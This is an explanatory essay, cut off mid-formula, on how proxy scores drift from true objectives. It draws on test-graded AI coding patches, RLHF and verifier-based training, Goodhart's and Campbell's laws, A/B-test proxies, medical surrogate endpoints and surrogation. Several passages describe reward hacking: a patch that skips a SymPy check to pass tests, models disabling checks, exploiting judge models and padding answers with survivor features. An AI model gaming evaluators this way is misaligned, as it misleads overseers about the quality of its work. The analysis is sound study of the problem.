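# Why a single score drifts from the objective it stands for, and how the gap can be narrowed

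## What is the gap between a score and the objective it stands for?

A proxy measure is a quantity that people use in place of something they care about but cannot easily measure. An exam mark, for instance, is a proxy for what a pupil has learned. Machine learning also depends on proxies. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) lists user ratings as proxies for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code.

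For example, a developer may ask a coding assistant, an AI system that writes and edits programs, to fix a bug in an open-source project. The developer wants a fix that the project's maintainers, who decide which changes enter the code, would keep. Finding that out takes a maintainer's time, and some faults surface only months later. So the developer uses the project's test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare the results with the expected ones. The tests take minutes and end in a pass or a fail.

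The *target* is the real objective, which is usually slow, expensive or impossible to measure in full. Here it is a fix that maintainers would keep, and the test result is the *proxy* that stands in for it. An *evaluator* is any procedure that scores a piece of work, whether it uses a test suite, a language model, a person or a mixture of these. A *verifier*, such as a test suite, is an evaluator that checks whether stated conditions hold, often with a pass or fail result. A *scalar score* is a single number that sums up the whole evaluation, here the share of the assistant's patches (sets of code edits) that pass. The *proxy gap* is the difference between the proxy's value and the value the target would give.

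Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe an example of this gap from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from 12 Python projects. SWE-bench grades a patch by running the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the same bug. One of the projects, the symbolic mathematics library SymPy, raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off. With evaluation off, the function that extracts a number's imaginary part returned a result that counted as true for any input, so SymPy rejected even real coordinates. The developers fixed this by testing explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. The patch from CodeStory, an AI coding tool, instead skips the check whenever evaluation is off. This removes the error and passes the tests, but it also lets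 SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates in that mode.

### One hundred patches

Suppose the assistant writes patches for 100 bugs and the test suite grades them all. Maintainers then carefully review every patch and count it as right if they would keep it.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Fails the tests | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

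The score is 60%, but only 50% of the patches are right. This 10-point gap doesn't show how many patches were misgraded, because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out. The suite passed 15 wrong patches (false positives), which raised the score, and failed 5 right ones (false negatives), which lowered it, so it misgraded 20 patches in total. With 15 mistakes of each kind, the score would have equaled the true 50%, even though the suite had misgraded 30 patches.

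An error rate also depends on its denominator, which varies between writers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty verifiers in training, defines the false-positive rate as the share of wrong responses that the verifier rewards (here 15 of 50, or 30%) and the false-negative rate as the share of right responses that it rejects (5 of 50, or 10%). Other writers divide the same 15 bad patches by the 60 that passed, which gives 25%.

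METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run something close to this exercise. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had screened for quality. False negatives were rare. In a small sample of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, the maintainers found only one bug for which the tests had rejected valid work. The tests in the invented table make this error more often.

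The "right" column is less reliable than it looks in the table. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without revealing who wrote them, and the maintainers accepted only about 68%. People who know the code well disagree about the finer details of a patch, so even expert review measures the objective imperfectly. What counts as right is also partly a decision. As *Checking the Checkers* points out, if the objective includes valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

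### The formal statement

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put the same idea in symbols. Let $x$ be the task and $y$ the output, here a bug report and a patch. The true objective $r^*(x,y)$ is what the developers actually want, and nobody observes it directly. The proxy reward $\tilde r(x,y)$ is what the evaluator returns. The proxy gap for a single output is

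$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

If right and pass count as 1, and wrong and fail as 0, a false positive has a gap of −1, a false negative +1, and a correctly graded patch 0. The average over the table is (5 − 15)/100 = −0.10, the same 10 points as before, and it is negative because the proxy passes more patches than are right. Dropping the signs before averaging gives 0.20, because 20 of the 100 patches are misgraded.

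Misspecification, in their definition, is a matter of order and not of size. A proxy is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the ordering that $r^*$ gives. An evaluator that awards every patch exactly ten points too many has a gap everywhere and misspecifies nothing, since the better of two patches still gets the higher score. (The formal theory of reward hacking, in which a rising proxy goes with a falling objective, builds on this notion of order.)

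*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures the ordering by its selection error, which can be computed from the table. This is the probability that, of two outputs with different true worth, the evaluator prefers the worse one, with a tie counting as half a mistake. Pairing each of the 50 right patches with each of the 50 wrong ones gives 2,500 pairs. The right patch passes and the wrong one fails in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, and the reverse happens in 5 × 15 = 75. The other 850 are ties, where both patches pass or both fail. The selection error is therefore (75 + 425)/2,500 = 0.20, compared with 0.50 for choosing at random.

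### Describing a system and choosing between systems

People use a score to describe a system, to choose between systems or to train one, and each use tolerates a different gap.

When a score is used to describe performance, its value has to be accurate. If it runs 10 points high, a project lead who reads 60% and plans for 60 usable fixes from 100 attempts will get 50. METR found that the pass rate under SWE-bench's automatic grader averaged about 24 percentage points above the rate at which maintainers would merge the patches, even after adjusting for the 68% baseline. The models it tested dated from 2024 and 2025, and none could revise a patch after feedback, as a human contributor would. Errors that cancel out don't make the description less accurate, though, and someone who knows that the score runs 10 points high can subtract 10.

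Scores that are too high can still help a buyer choose between assistants, as long as they rank the assistants correctly. If every assistant's score is 10 points too high, the best assistant still comes first, and METR says explicitly that its result is no reason to stop comparing models by benchmark. The ranking can be wrong when the gap differs between systems. Suppose a second assistant passes the tests on 64 bugs but fixes only 46 correctly, perhaps because it silences more checks. A buyer who goes by the score would choose the worse product. There is a hint of such a difference in METR's data. The maintainers reviewed 61 passing patches from GPT-5 and 60 from Claude Opus 4, yet GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

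The same logic applies to choosing among patches. Picking at random from all 100 gives a correct patch half the time, and picking from only the 60 that pass raises the chance to 75%. So a test suite can still be well worth running as a filter even when its pass rate overstates the share of correct patches by 10 points.

### What training does with a score

Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the system. The model produces several patches for the same bug, the evaluator scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make patches with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The cycle then repeats with the changed model. Because the update depends only on the score, the model learns nothing from what the evaluator misses. The Qwen Team (2026) notes in *The Verification Horizon*, about its own coding models, that false positives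 strengthen bad behaviour and false negatives penalise good behaviour.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model. People compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. A reward model then learns to assign each response a number such that the difference between two numbers predicts the choice. In the usual formula, due to Bradley and Terry, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$: equal numbers mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The main model then trains to maximise

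$$\mathbb{E}[r_\phi(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, and the second term is a penalty that grows as the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, drifts from a reference copy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program, such as a mathematics checker or a test suite. The Qwen Team builds its verifiers from changes already merged into real projects. An automated pipeline separates each change into the fix and its tests, restores the code to its buggy state, and keeps the tests only if they fail on the buggy code and pass on the fixed code. The reward depends on whether a patch passes these tests. The pipeline guarantees only that the tests distinguish one buggy version from one fixed version, so they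 may still pass other bad patches or fail other good ones.

Learned reward models and programmed verifiers fail in different ways. A reward model can grade anything, including an essay or a piece of advice, but it also learns to reward whatever went along with people's approval, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting. A programmed verifier works only where somebody can write down the condition to be met, and it doesn't check anything else. Within that limit it can be very good. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of tasks in which AI agents operate ordinary software, compared programmed checks and a language model prompted as a judge with human annotators on 120 completed tasks. The programmed checks agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks and the language model on 95. The checks could read the exact state of the application, while the model had to infer some of it from partial evidence.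 Perhaps because of results like this, people often treat the reward in RLVR as exact. *Checking the Checkers* identifies this habit as the new element in an old problem.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models mathematically how the gap affects training and finds that the outcome depends on one quantity, the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. When this difference is positive, wrong answers die out and scoring errors mainly slow the learning, but when it is negative, wrong answers take over. For the 100 patches, the difference is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, well above zero.

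That is reassuring only if the errors are random. *Checking the Checkers* calls an error random when, among equally correct responses, it does not depend on the task or the response, and systematic when it depends on a property of the response, which a model can learn to produce. The table does not distinguish the two. The 15 wrong patches may have passed because of flaky tests, which would teach the model nothing consistent, or because they all disabled a check, which would teach it to disable checks. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of systematic errors on arithmetic tasks. Systematic false negatives behaved much like random noise, while systematic false positives led to anything from a premature plateau to a collapse in performance.

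Arunkumar and colleagues could measure the gap between score and objective directly because they chose a task where a program could compute the truth. A small language model had to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked an action, and the program could identify which features of the situation had decided the outcome. Training against a flawed verifier did no harm when the flaw left the ranking of explanations intact. A second verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, which a model can satisfy by citing nearly everything. Training against it ended with a verifier score of 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A third verifier checked only the decision word, allow or block. Every explanation soon received full marks, and because the scores no longer differed, 137 of 150 training steps produced no learning signal. These results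 cover one kind of task and one training recipe, but they suggest that training needs a score that keeps separating good work from bad as the work changes.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and social scientists encountered this problem half a century ago. In the early 1970s, central banks began using the money supply to guide their efforts to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income, but by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. According to Charles Goodhart's account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen, though the oil shock and a property boom and bust had also disturbed the economy.

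In *Problems of monetary management* (1975), a paper presented at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney and published by the conference, the British economist Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". He meant it as a humorous aside and says that it rested on limited observation, without deeper analysis. In 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her "target" is the proxy, the number people try to hit.

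The American psychologist Donald Campbell had presented a version of his own law at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, and it appeared in print as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Writing about the evaluation of government programmes, he argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. That last point goes further than Goodhart, who said only that the measure stops working. Campbell's example was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Where superiors pressed for a high rate, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some he had not committed. These confessions raised the clearance rate but made the outcomes less just.

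Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. He thought school achievement tests could be valuable as long as teachers taught for general competence. But schools in the US city of Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. When an outside evaluator found out, the contractors replied that the agreed goal had been a higher score on that test.

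## Why are cheap measures chosen over the real objective?

Texarkana's schools wanted pupils to learn, but they paid for test scores because they could write scores into a contract. Scores were also inexpensive to obtain and available within the school year, and both sides saw the same number. People who settle for a proxy usually have similar reasons, which are often good.

A measure can be attractive for its speed, low noise and repeatability as well as its low price. A developer who gets a quick result can try another fix the same afternoon. Low noise makes small improvements detectable without a huge sample. Unless a test is flaky, it gives the same result for the same patch every time, whereas two maintainers may disagree. Repeatable results are also easier to defend, because a contributor whose patch fails can rerun the test to confirm the failure, but can only argue with a reviewer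 who dislikes the patch.

The price of each reading doesn't include the price of building the measure. For a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training tasks for AI models. Each task comes with its own grader, and most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. That price is spread over many attempts, because a model repeats the same task in training. Over 64 attempts, a $1,000 task comes to about $16 an attempt. Paying an expert $50 to grade each of those attempts would cost $3,200. Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, estimates that the computing for a task in training costs less than that, roughly $2,400.

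A cheap measure can still be poor value if it provides little evidence of whether the objective was met. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) therefore divides the cost of a piece of evidence by its decisiveness, scored from 0 to 1, to get its effective cost. For example, a $50 review that nearly settles whether a patch is good might score 0.9, giving an effective cost of about $56. A $0.10 test that scored only 0.001 would have an effective cost of $100.

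Sometimes there are too few reviewers to check every submission against the real objective. You et al. model a scientific venue that receives more claims than its reviewers can check, and a software project can have the same problem. If 100 patches arrive each week and the maintainers can properly check 20, the other 80 must wait or get a quicker check. Coding assistants worsen the shortage because they reduce the effort of writing a patch more than the effort of reviewing one.

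### Twenty reviews or 10,000 test runs

Suppose a project lead has $1,000 to find out what share of an assistant's patches the maintainers would keep. Expert grading at $50 a patch buys 20 readings, and a test at $0.10 buys 10,000. A common yardstick for such an estimate is its mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, which splits into two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

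The bias $b$ is how far the measure is off on average, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single reading, and $n$ is the number of readings. Taking more readings reduces the error from random variation but doesn't change the bias.

If both measures have a standard deviation of 0.4, as a pass-or-fail verdict does when four patches in five pass, and the experts are unbiased, then expert grading has a mean squared error of 0.16/20 = 0.008. If the test scores 5 percentage points too high, a bias of 0.05, its mean squared error is 0.0025 + 0.000016, or about 0.0025. Taking square roots, the experts' estimate is typically off by about 9 points and the test's by 5. The test has the smaller error until its bias exceeds about 0.09, so someone who knows it is biased can still be rational to choose it.

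The test loses its advantage with a bigger budget. Nearly all of its error is bias, which more spending doesn't reduce, while the experts' error falls with every review. At $3,200 the lead can afford 64 reviews, and the two methods are equally accurate.

A bigger bias also changes the result. The suite that graded the 100 invented patches scored them 10 points too high, which is just over the limit. With METR's gap of about 24 points, the test's error would be 0.058, and three expert reviews, with an error of 0.053, would be more accurate than 10,000 test runs. Correcting for the bias also requires some expert reviews, and systematic methods exist for combining many cheap scores with a few costly labels.

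Cheap tests work best for comparing two assistants, provided the bias is the same for both. With 20 expert reviews each, the assistants' scores would have to differ by about 25 points to stand out clearly from the noise. With 10,000 test runs each, a difference of just over one point would be enough.

The sum depends on having 10,000 independent readings, which require 10,000 different bugs, and few projects have that many. More importantly, it also depends on the bias staying fixed, but training a model against the test changes the bias.

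### Proxies for a slow outcome

Online companies face the same trade-off with millions of users. Many judge their success by a *north star* metric, such as the number of people who use the product each day. Before launching a change, a company runs an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while others keep the old one. After a week or two, the effect on the north star is often too small to tell from noise, and it may fade or grow as people get used to the change. So teams look for a measure that responds sooner to a change, such as whether users found a satisfying video on the homepage.

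Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, compared 70 short-term metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. They measured each metric's sensitivity (the share of experiments in which it changed by a statistically significant amount) and its correlation with the long-term change in the north star metric. More sensitive metrics tended to correlate less with that long-term change. The north star's own short-term value had the highest correlation and the lowest sensitivity.

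Their method combines several metrics into a weighted average. It searches for sets of weights where any gain in sensitivity would reduce correlation, known together as a Pareto front, and the team then picks one set. Zito and colleagues checked their choice on more than 500 experiments over the following six months. The proxy reached significance 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. In experiments where the long-term north star moved significantly, the proxy did so 72% of the time and the short-term north star about 40%. The proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction, although in other analyses this had happened in fewer than 1% of experiments. However, the "long-term" value was only the average number of daily users over the last seven days of the 30-day experiments behind the proxy.

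How much agreement to give up for sensitivity depends on the size of the experiment. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise}/\text{spread}}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome. The noise is the variance of the measurement error within one experiment, and the spread is the variance of the proxy's true effects across experiments. A proxy with $\rho = 0.8$ and noise three times the spread has a quality of 0.8/√(1 + 3) = 0.40. A less noisy proxy with $\rho = 0.5$ and noise a fifth of the spread has a higher quality, 0.46. With ten times as many users, the noise falls to a tenth of its previous level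 and the qualities become 0.70 and 0.50, so the more strongly correlated proxy is the better choice.

Nobody observes the true effects, so Tripuraneni and colleagues estimate them from 307 past A/B tests. A raw correlation between the proxy and the north star would be misleading, because the same users produce both numbers. If the group with the new version happens to have keener users, both numbers rise together even if the change did nothing. The researchers use a statistical model to separate this shared noise from real variation between experiments. They then set the weights with a calculation that investors use to balance returns against risk.

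The test score is the number of past experiments in which the proxy and the long-term outcome both moved significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which they moved in opposite directions, scaled to a maximum of 1. On experiments kept out of the fitting, the new proxy scored 0.67, a modest gain over the 0.61 of an older method that uses the same weights for every experiment. The most sensitive single metric, which moved significantly in 37% of the experiments, scored only 0.22. The method also relies on future experiments resembling past ones, which is least likely when a company tries something new.

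In many experiments the company can measure its north star, the outcome it ultimately wants to improve, but the measurement is too noisy. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes deciding by a weighted average of the effects on the proxy and the north star, with more weight on the north star as the experiment grows. In a Netflix programme where clicks serve as a proxy for plays, about 60% of the tested variants had a significant effect on clicks and about 25% on plays. With 5 million users in each group, the best blend put 52% of the weight on clicks and 48% on plays. Below about 2 million users per group it used only clicks, and at 25 million it put about 90% of the weight on plays.

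Chou estimates that a team choosing by clicks alone would gain more plays than a team choosing by plays alone, at every experiment size in the data. A blend of the two would do better than either. These are expected gains from a model fitted to only 15 A/B tests, not the results of decisions Netflix later made.

Chou also simulated changes that had no true effect on the north star. A rule based on the north star wrongly approved 5% of them, whatever the size of the experiment. A rule based on an imperfect proxy wrongly approved more than 5%, and its error rate rose with the number of users because a large experiment can detect even a tiny real effect on the proxy. Similarly, running a biased test ten thousand times gives a very precise estimate of the wrong number.

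### Surrogate endpoints and health costs

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a laboratory value or physical sign that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. Researchers use surrogates because deaths may be too rare or too slow to study in a trial of practical size. For a surrogate to be reliable, a treatment's effect on it has to predict the treatment's effect on survival, which is a much stronger condition than correlation between the surrogate and survival.

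The statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict version in 1989. Let $Z$ be the treatment a patient receives, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome. The surrogate must be related to the outcome, and it must also satisfy

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

The condition is that once a doctor knows the surrogate reading, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help predict the outcome. The surrogate then captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. A drug doesn't meet this condition if it harms patients in a way the surrogate doesn't capture.

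The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known case of such harm. A heart attack can leave patients with extra beats in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can kill. So it seemed reasonable to expect that suppressing the extra beats with a drug would save lives, and a portable heart monitor could count them.

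CAST's investigators enrolled people who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. They gave each patient one of three drugs, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats it suppressed to stay on it or take a placebo. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had passed the first stage. Every randomised patient had therefore already responded to the drug on the proxy measure, extra beats.

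They cut short the trial of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%), after an average of ten months. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), a summary by the American College of Cardiology, puts survival at one year at 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo. The risk of death from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, was 3.6 times as high on the drugs as on placebo. The count of extra beats did not reflect whatever harm the drugs were doing.

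A surrogate's failure, like its success, is evidence about the particular patients and drugs studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the two drugs, accepts the warning against giving it to people who have had a heart attack and whose hearts pump weakly, but objects that doctors extended the result to other heart diseases without direct evidence.

A proxy can also fail some people much more than others. US health systems use commercial algorithms to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. Judging need takes a clinician's time, whereas billing records already contain every patient's costs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm that predicts costs and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same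 risk score. Because of unequal access to care, less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same level of need.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that this bias cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half. Removing it would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An algorithm could make this mistake even if it predicted costs perfectly. The single bias figure in the budget sum might not reveal the mistake either, because overestimating one group's needs and underestimating another's can average out to zero.

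### What AI training demands of a measure

Training an AI model takes so many scores that most careful measures are impractical. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team says a training score must be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable score is cheap enough to produce in the quantities that training needs. A faithful score reflects what the user really wants rather than a narrow substitute. A robust score stays sound on unusual or adversarial work and as the model in training gets stronger. In the budget sum, scalability concerns the price, faithfulness concerns the bias on today's patches, and robustness concerns whether that bias stays the same.

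The Qwen Team argues that most existing evaluators meet only two of the three. (A judge model is a language model that grades the work of a model.)

| Evaluator | Scalable? | Faithful? | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | No: they cover a thin layer of what the user wants | Relatively |
| Judge models | Yes | Yes | No: a stronger model can exploit them |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

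Tests check only part of what users want, partly because users often can't describe it fully until they see it go wrong. Some coding tasks that the Qwen Team examined had instructions of only a few words or referred to private chats that the model could not open. Some tests passed only if the output repeated the original developers' spelling mistakes. Judge models can also assess a patch's design and readability, but their verdicts depend partly on how the work is presented, which a model can learn to influence. Experts are harder to fool but can't grade millions of attempts.

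The table is a rough guide, and the results from OpenComputer and METR include exceptions to its ratings of tests and experts. The Qwen Team bases its classification on experience with coding models and does not prove that an evaluator with all three properties is impossible.

How easily a task can be graded also influences what models practise. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies favour "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and expected rapid growth in training on office work such as filing expense reports. A researcher at a smaller AI company said that many coding solutions may pass the unit tests, but the tests don't reward those that make better engineering trade-offs.

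### When people treat the measure as the goal

People may keep a proxy after they have forgotten why they chose it. In 2012 the accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler coined the term *surrogation* for managers' tendency to lose sight of a strategy and treat its measure as the strategy. For instance, a manager who wants satisfied customers comes to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. The researchers suggested that people replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing.

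In their research, paying managers according to a measure strengthened surrogation, and using several measures weakened this effect. But managers still favoured the measure without any incentive, and even when favouring it cost them money. A later study by Black, Meservy, Tayler and Williams (2021) found that giving managers a measure could be enough to cause surrogation.

Harris and Tayler (2019) give the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank whose strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers. It measured this by cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. The bank came to pursue cross-selling instead of the relationships, which led to a scandal over fraudulent accounts. Some executives nevertheless encourage this substitution, known as surrogation. In a small field study of 27 managers, Reinking, Arnold and Sutton found that executives designed dashboards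 to make staff work towards the displayed measures. Managers who thought the measures matched the strategy also reported better performance, but this was their own assessment.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with adopting a proxy metric. C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for replacing complex values with simple metrics, and objects that the metrics distort those values. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth agrees that proxies distort values, because by definition they leave something out. But he points out that a proxy also lets people make decisions when the full value is too complicated to measure, so distortion alone doesn't make it bad on balance. He asks instead when maximising a proxy leads to worse outcomes.

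Neth starts from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in which the world has several valuable features, each with a minimum level, and resources are limited. The proxy includes only some of the features. Maximising it eventually pushes all the others to their minimums, because any resources spent on them could raise the proxy instead. This does harm only if the neglected features matter enough, for which Neth gives two conditions. Under *Minimal Balance*, the best achievable world keeps at least one neglected feature above its minimum, so maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. Under *Actual Balance*, some neglected feature is above its minimum today, and any achievable world in which it fell to the minimum would be worse than the present one, so maximising the proxy ends up worse than doing nothing.

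His example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, which cannot fall below zero. True value is $x + y$, resources limit the world to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the proxy is happiness alone. The best world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising the proxy gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This lowers true value from 6 to 4.25 for a society that starts with 3 of each, but raises it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, for one that starts with 2 of each, which still leaves it far below the best world.

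The *ideal proxy loss* is Neth's term for the difference in value between the best world and the one the proxy leads to, here about 2.4. Measuring and pursuing the true value is worthwhile as long as the cost is no higher than this loss. This is the same choice as the one between the test and the expert, except that the proxy now changes the world as well as describing it. Calculating the loss exactly would require already knowing the true value, so in practice people have to guess it.

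Nguyen's and Neth's objections lead to different verdicts on a metric that people adopt but never optimise very hard. Neth's results concern maximisation over the long run, so they give little reason to object to such a metric. If the harm is distorted values, as Nguyen argues, adopting the metric may be enough to cause it. Research on surrogation gives Nguyen some support, because managers began to favour a measure after merely receiving it. But a manager's choice in a study is very different from a lasting change in what that person values.

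## Why can a single score be gamed?

Reducing a piece of work to a single number can cause three kinds of loss, one of which is leaving out a quality. In Neth's example, a society that maximises happiness loses all its beauty because the proxy doesn't include beauty.

Suppose a maintainer judges patches on whether they fix the bug, are secure and are readable to others. *Omission* means the evaluator never checks one of these qualities. A test suite only runs the code, so an unreadable patch scores as well as a clear one.

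*Offsetting* means the evaluator looks at every quality but lets a strength make up for a weakness. A patch that scores 10 for the fix, 10 for readability and 1 for security averages 7, the same as a patch that scores 7 on all three, although the maintainer would probably reject the insecure one.

*Lost detail* means that the number doesn't show where the work failed or how sure the evaluator was. An average of 7 can hide a security mark of 1. A 7 from a judge model may reflect confidence that the patch is decent, or complete uncertainty about whether it is excellent or useless. Wang and colleagues describe reward model scores as uncalibrated, meaning that the size of a score doesn't correspond to a known level of quality or certainty.

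Omission and offsetting make it possible to raise a score without serving the target, and lost detail makes this harder to notice.

A score can leave out some things safely but not others. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy score counts only the attic and the bedroom, a choice of rooms with a higher proxy score is always at least as good for the owner. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the first is worth 1 to the owner and the second is worth 2.

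Offsetting works similarly. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives one point per room is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, by two points to one, even though they are worth only 2.5. Roughly, leaving details out is safe when together they matter no more than any single detail that is kept. To check this for a patch, a project lead would need to know how much each omitted quality matters.

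### Different work with the same score

Wang and colleagues build omission and lost detail into what they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. They suppose that the true objective depends on a rich set of features $z$, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, which nobody can measure perfectly. The evaluator's score is then

$$e(x,y) = C(z; x, y)$$

where $C$ is a compression operator, a rule that turns the many features into one score. Pass-or-fail checking, the limited capacity of a reward model and the limited amount of text it can read at once all contribute to the compression. As a result, many different behaviours receive the same score. Wang and colleagues call such a group an equivalence class, and their example is a valid mathematical proof that ties with a completely fabricated argument. The two SymPy patches are a real case: the developers' fix and the patch that skipped the check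 both passed the tests.

Ten yes-or-no qualities allow 1,024 kinds of patch, but a test suite returns only pass or fail, so at least 512 kinds must get the same result. A finer scale doesn't necessarily help, because even a score with six decimal places can't separate a readable patch from an unreadable one if the evaluator never considered readability.

Two equally good patches should tie, but a tie causes trouble when one patch is worse and easier to produce. For example, silencing an error may take one line, while fixing the bug properly requires finding its cause. Wang and colleagues argue that training pushes models towards such shortcuts because they are an easier way to get a high score.

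Evaluators that check only the final answer can't tell apart a model that works out a solution and one that guesses it and invents a derivation. Wang and colleagues use the term "survivor features" for traits, such as length or formatting, that still affect the score after compression and that a model can add without improving the answer.

The compression step is close to true by definition, because any score contains less information than a full description of the work. It explains why an honest solution and an empty one can get the same score, but not how far someone will neglect the qualities the score leaves out, which economists have a theory to explain.

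### Paying for one task out of two

Suppose an assistant has 10 units of effort to divide between a measured quality, $m$, and an unmeasured one, $u$. For a patch, $m$ might be the effort spent on passing the tests and $u$ the effort spent on making the code maintainable. The target is $\sqrt{mu}$, so a patch needs both.

| Effort on $m$ (the score) | Effort on $u$ | Target, $\sqrt{mu}$ |
|---|---|---|
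| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

An even split gives the best result, 5, while pursuing $m$ alone doubles the score and reduces the target to 0. The test already measures $m$ exactly, so a more precise one would not help. The loss occurs because the target requires both qualities. If the target were $m + u$, every split would be worth 10 and the assistant could pursue $m$ without harm.

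*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) developed the general theory for employers and workers. It began with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test, and preferred a fixed wage.

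Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports the critics under some conditions. In one version, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the contractor provides neither of these, the job is worth nothing to the homeowner. If the contract pays a bonus for finishing on time, the contractor puts all his effort into speed. If it pays a fixed wage, he will work up to a comfortable limit and divide his effort as the homeowner asks. Among the contracts the model considers, the best therefore has no bonus. The $\sqrt{mu}$ example has the same structure, because the target is zero whenever $u$ is zero.

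In less extreme cases, a small bonus can be worthwhile. Suppose a teacher's work on basic skills is measured exactly and her work on higher-level thinking not at all. From Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best rate of pay for the measured work is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

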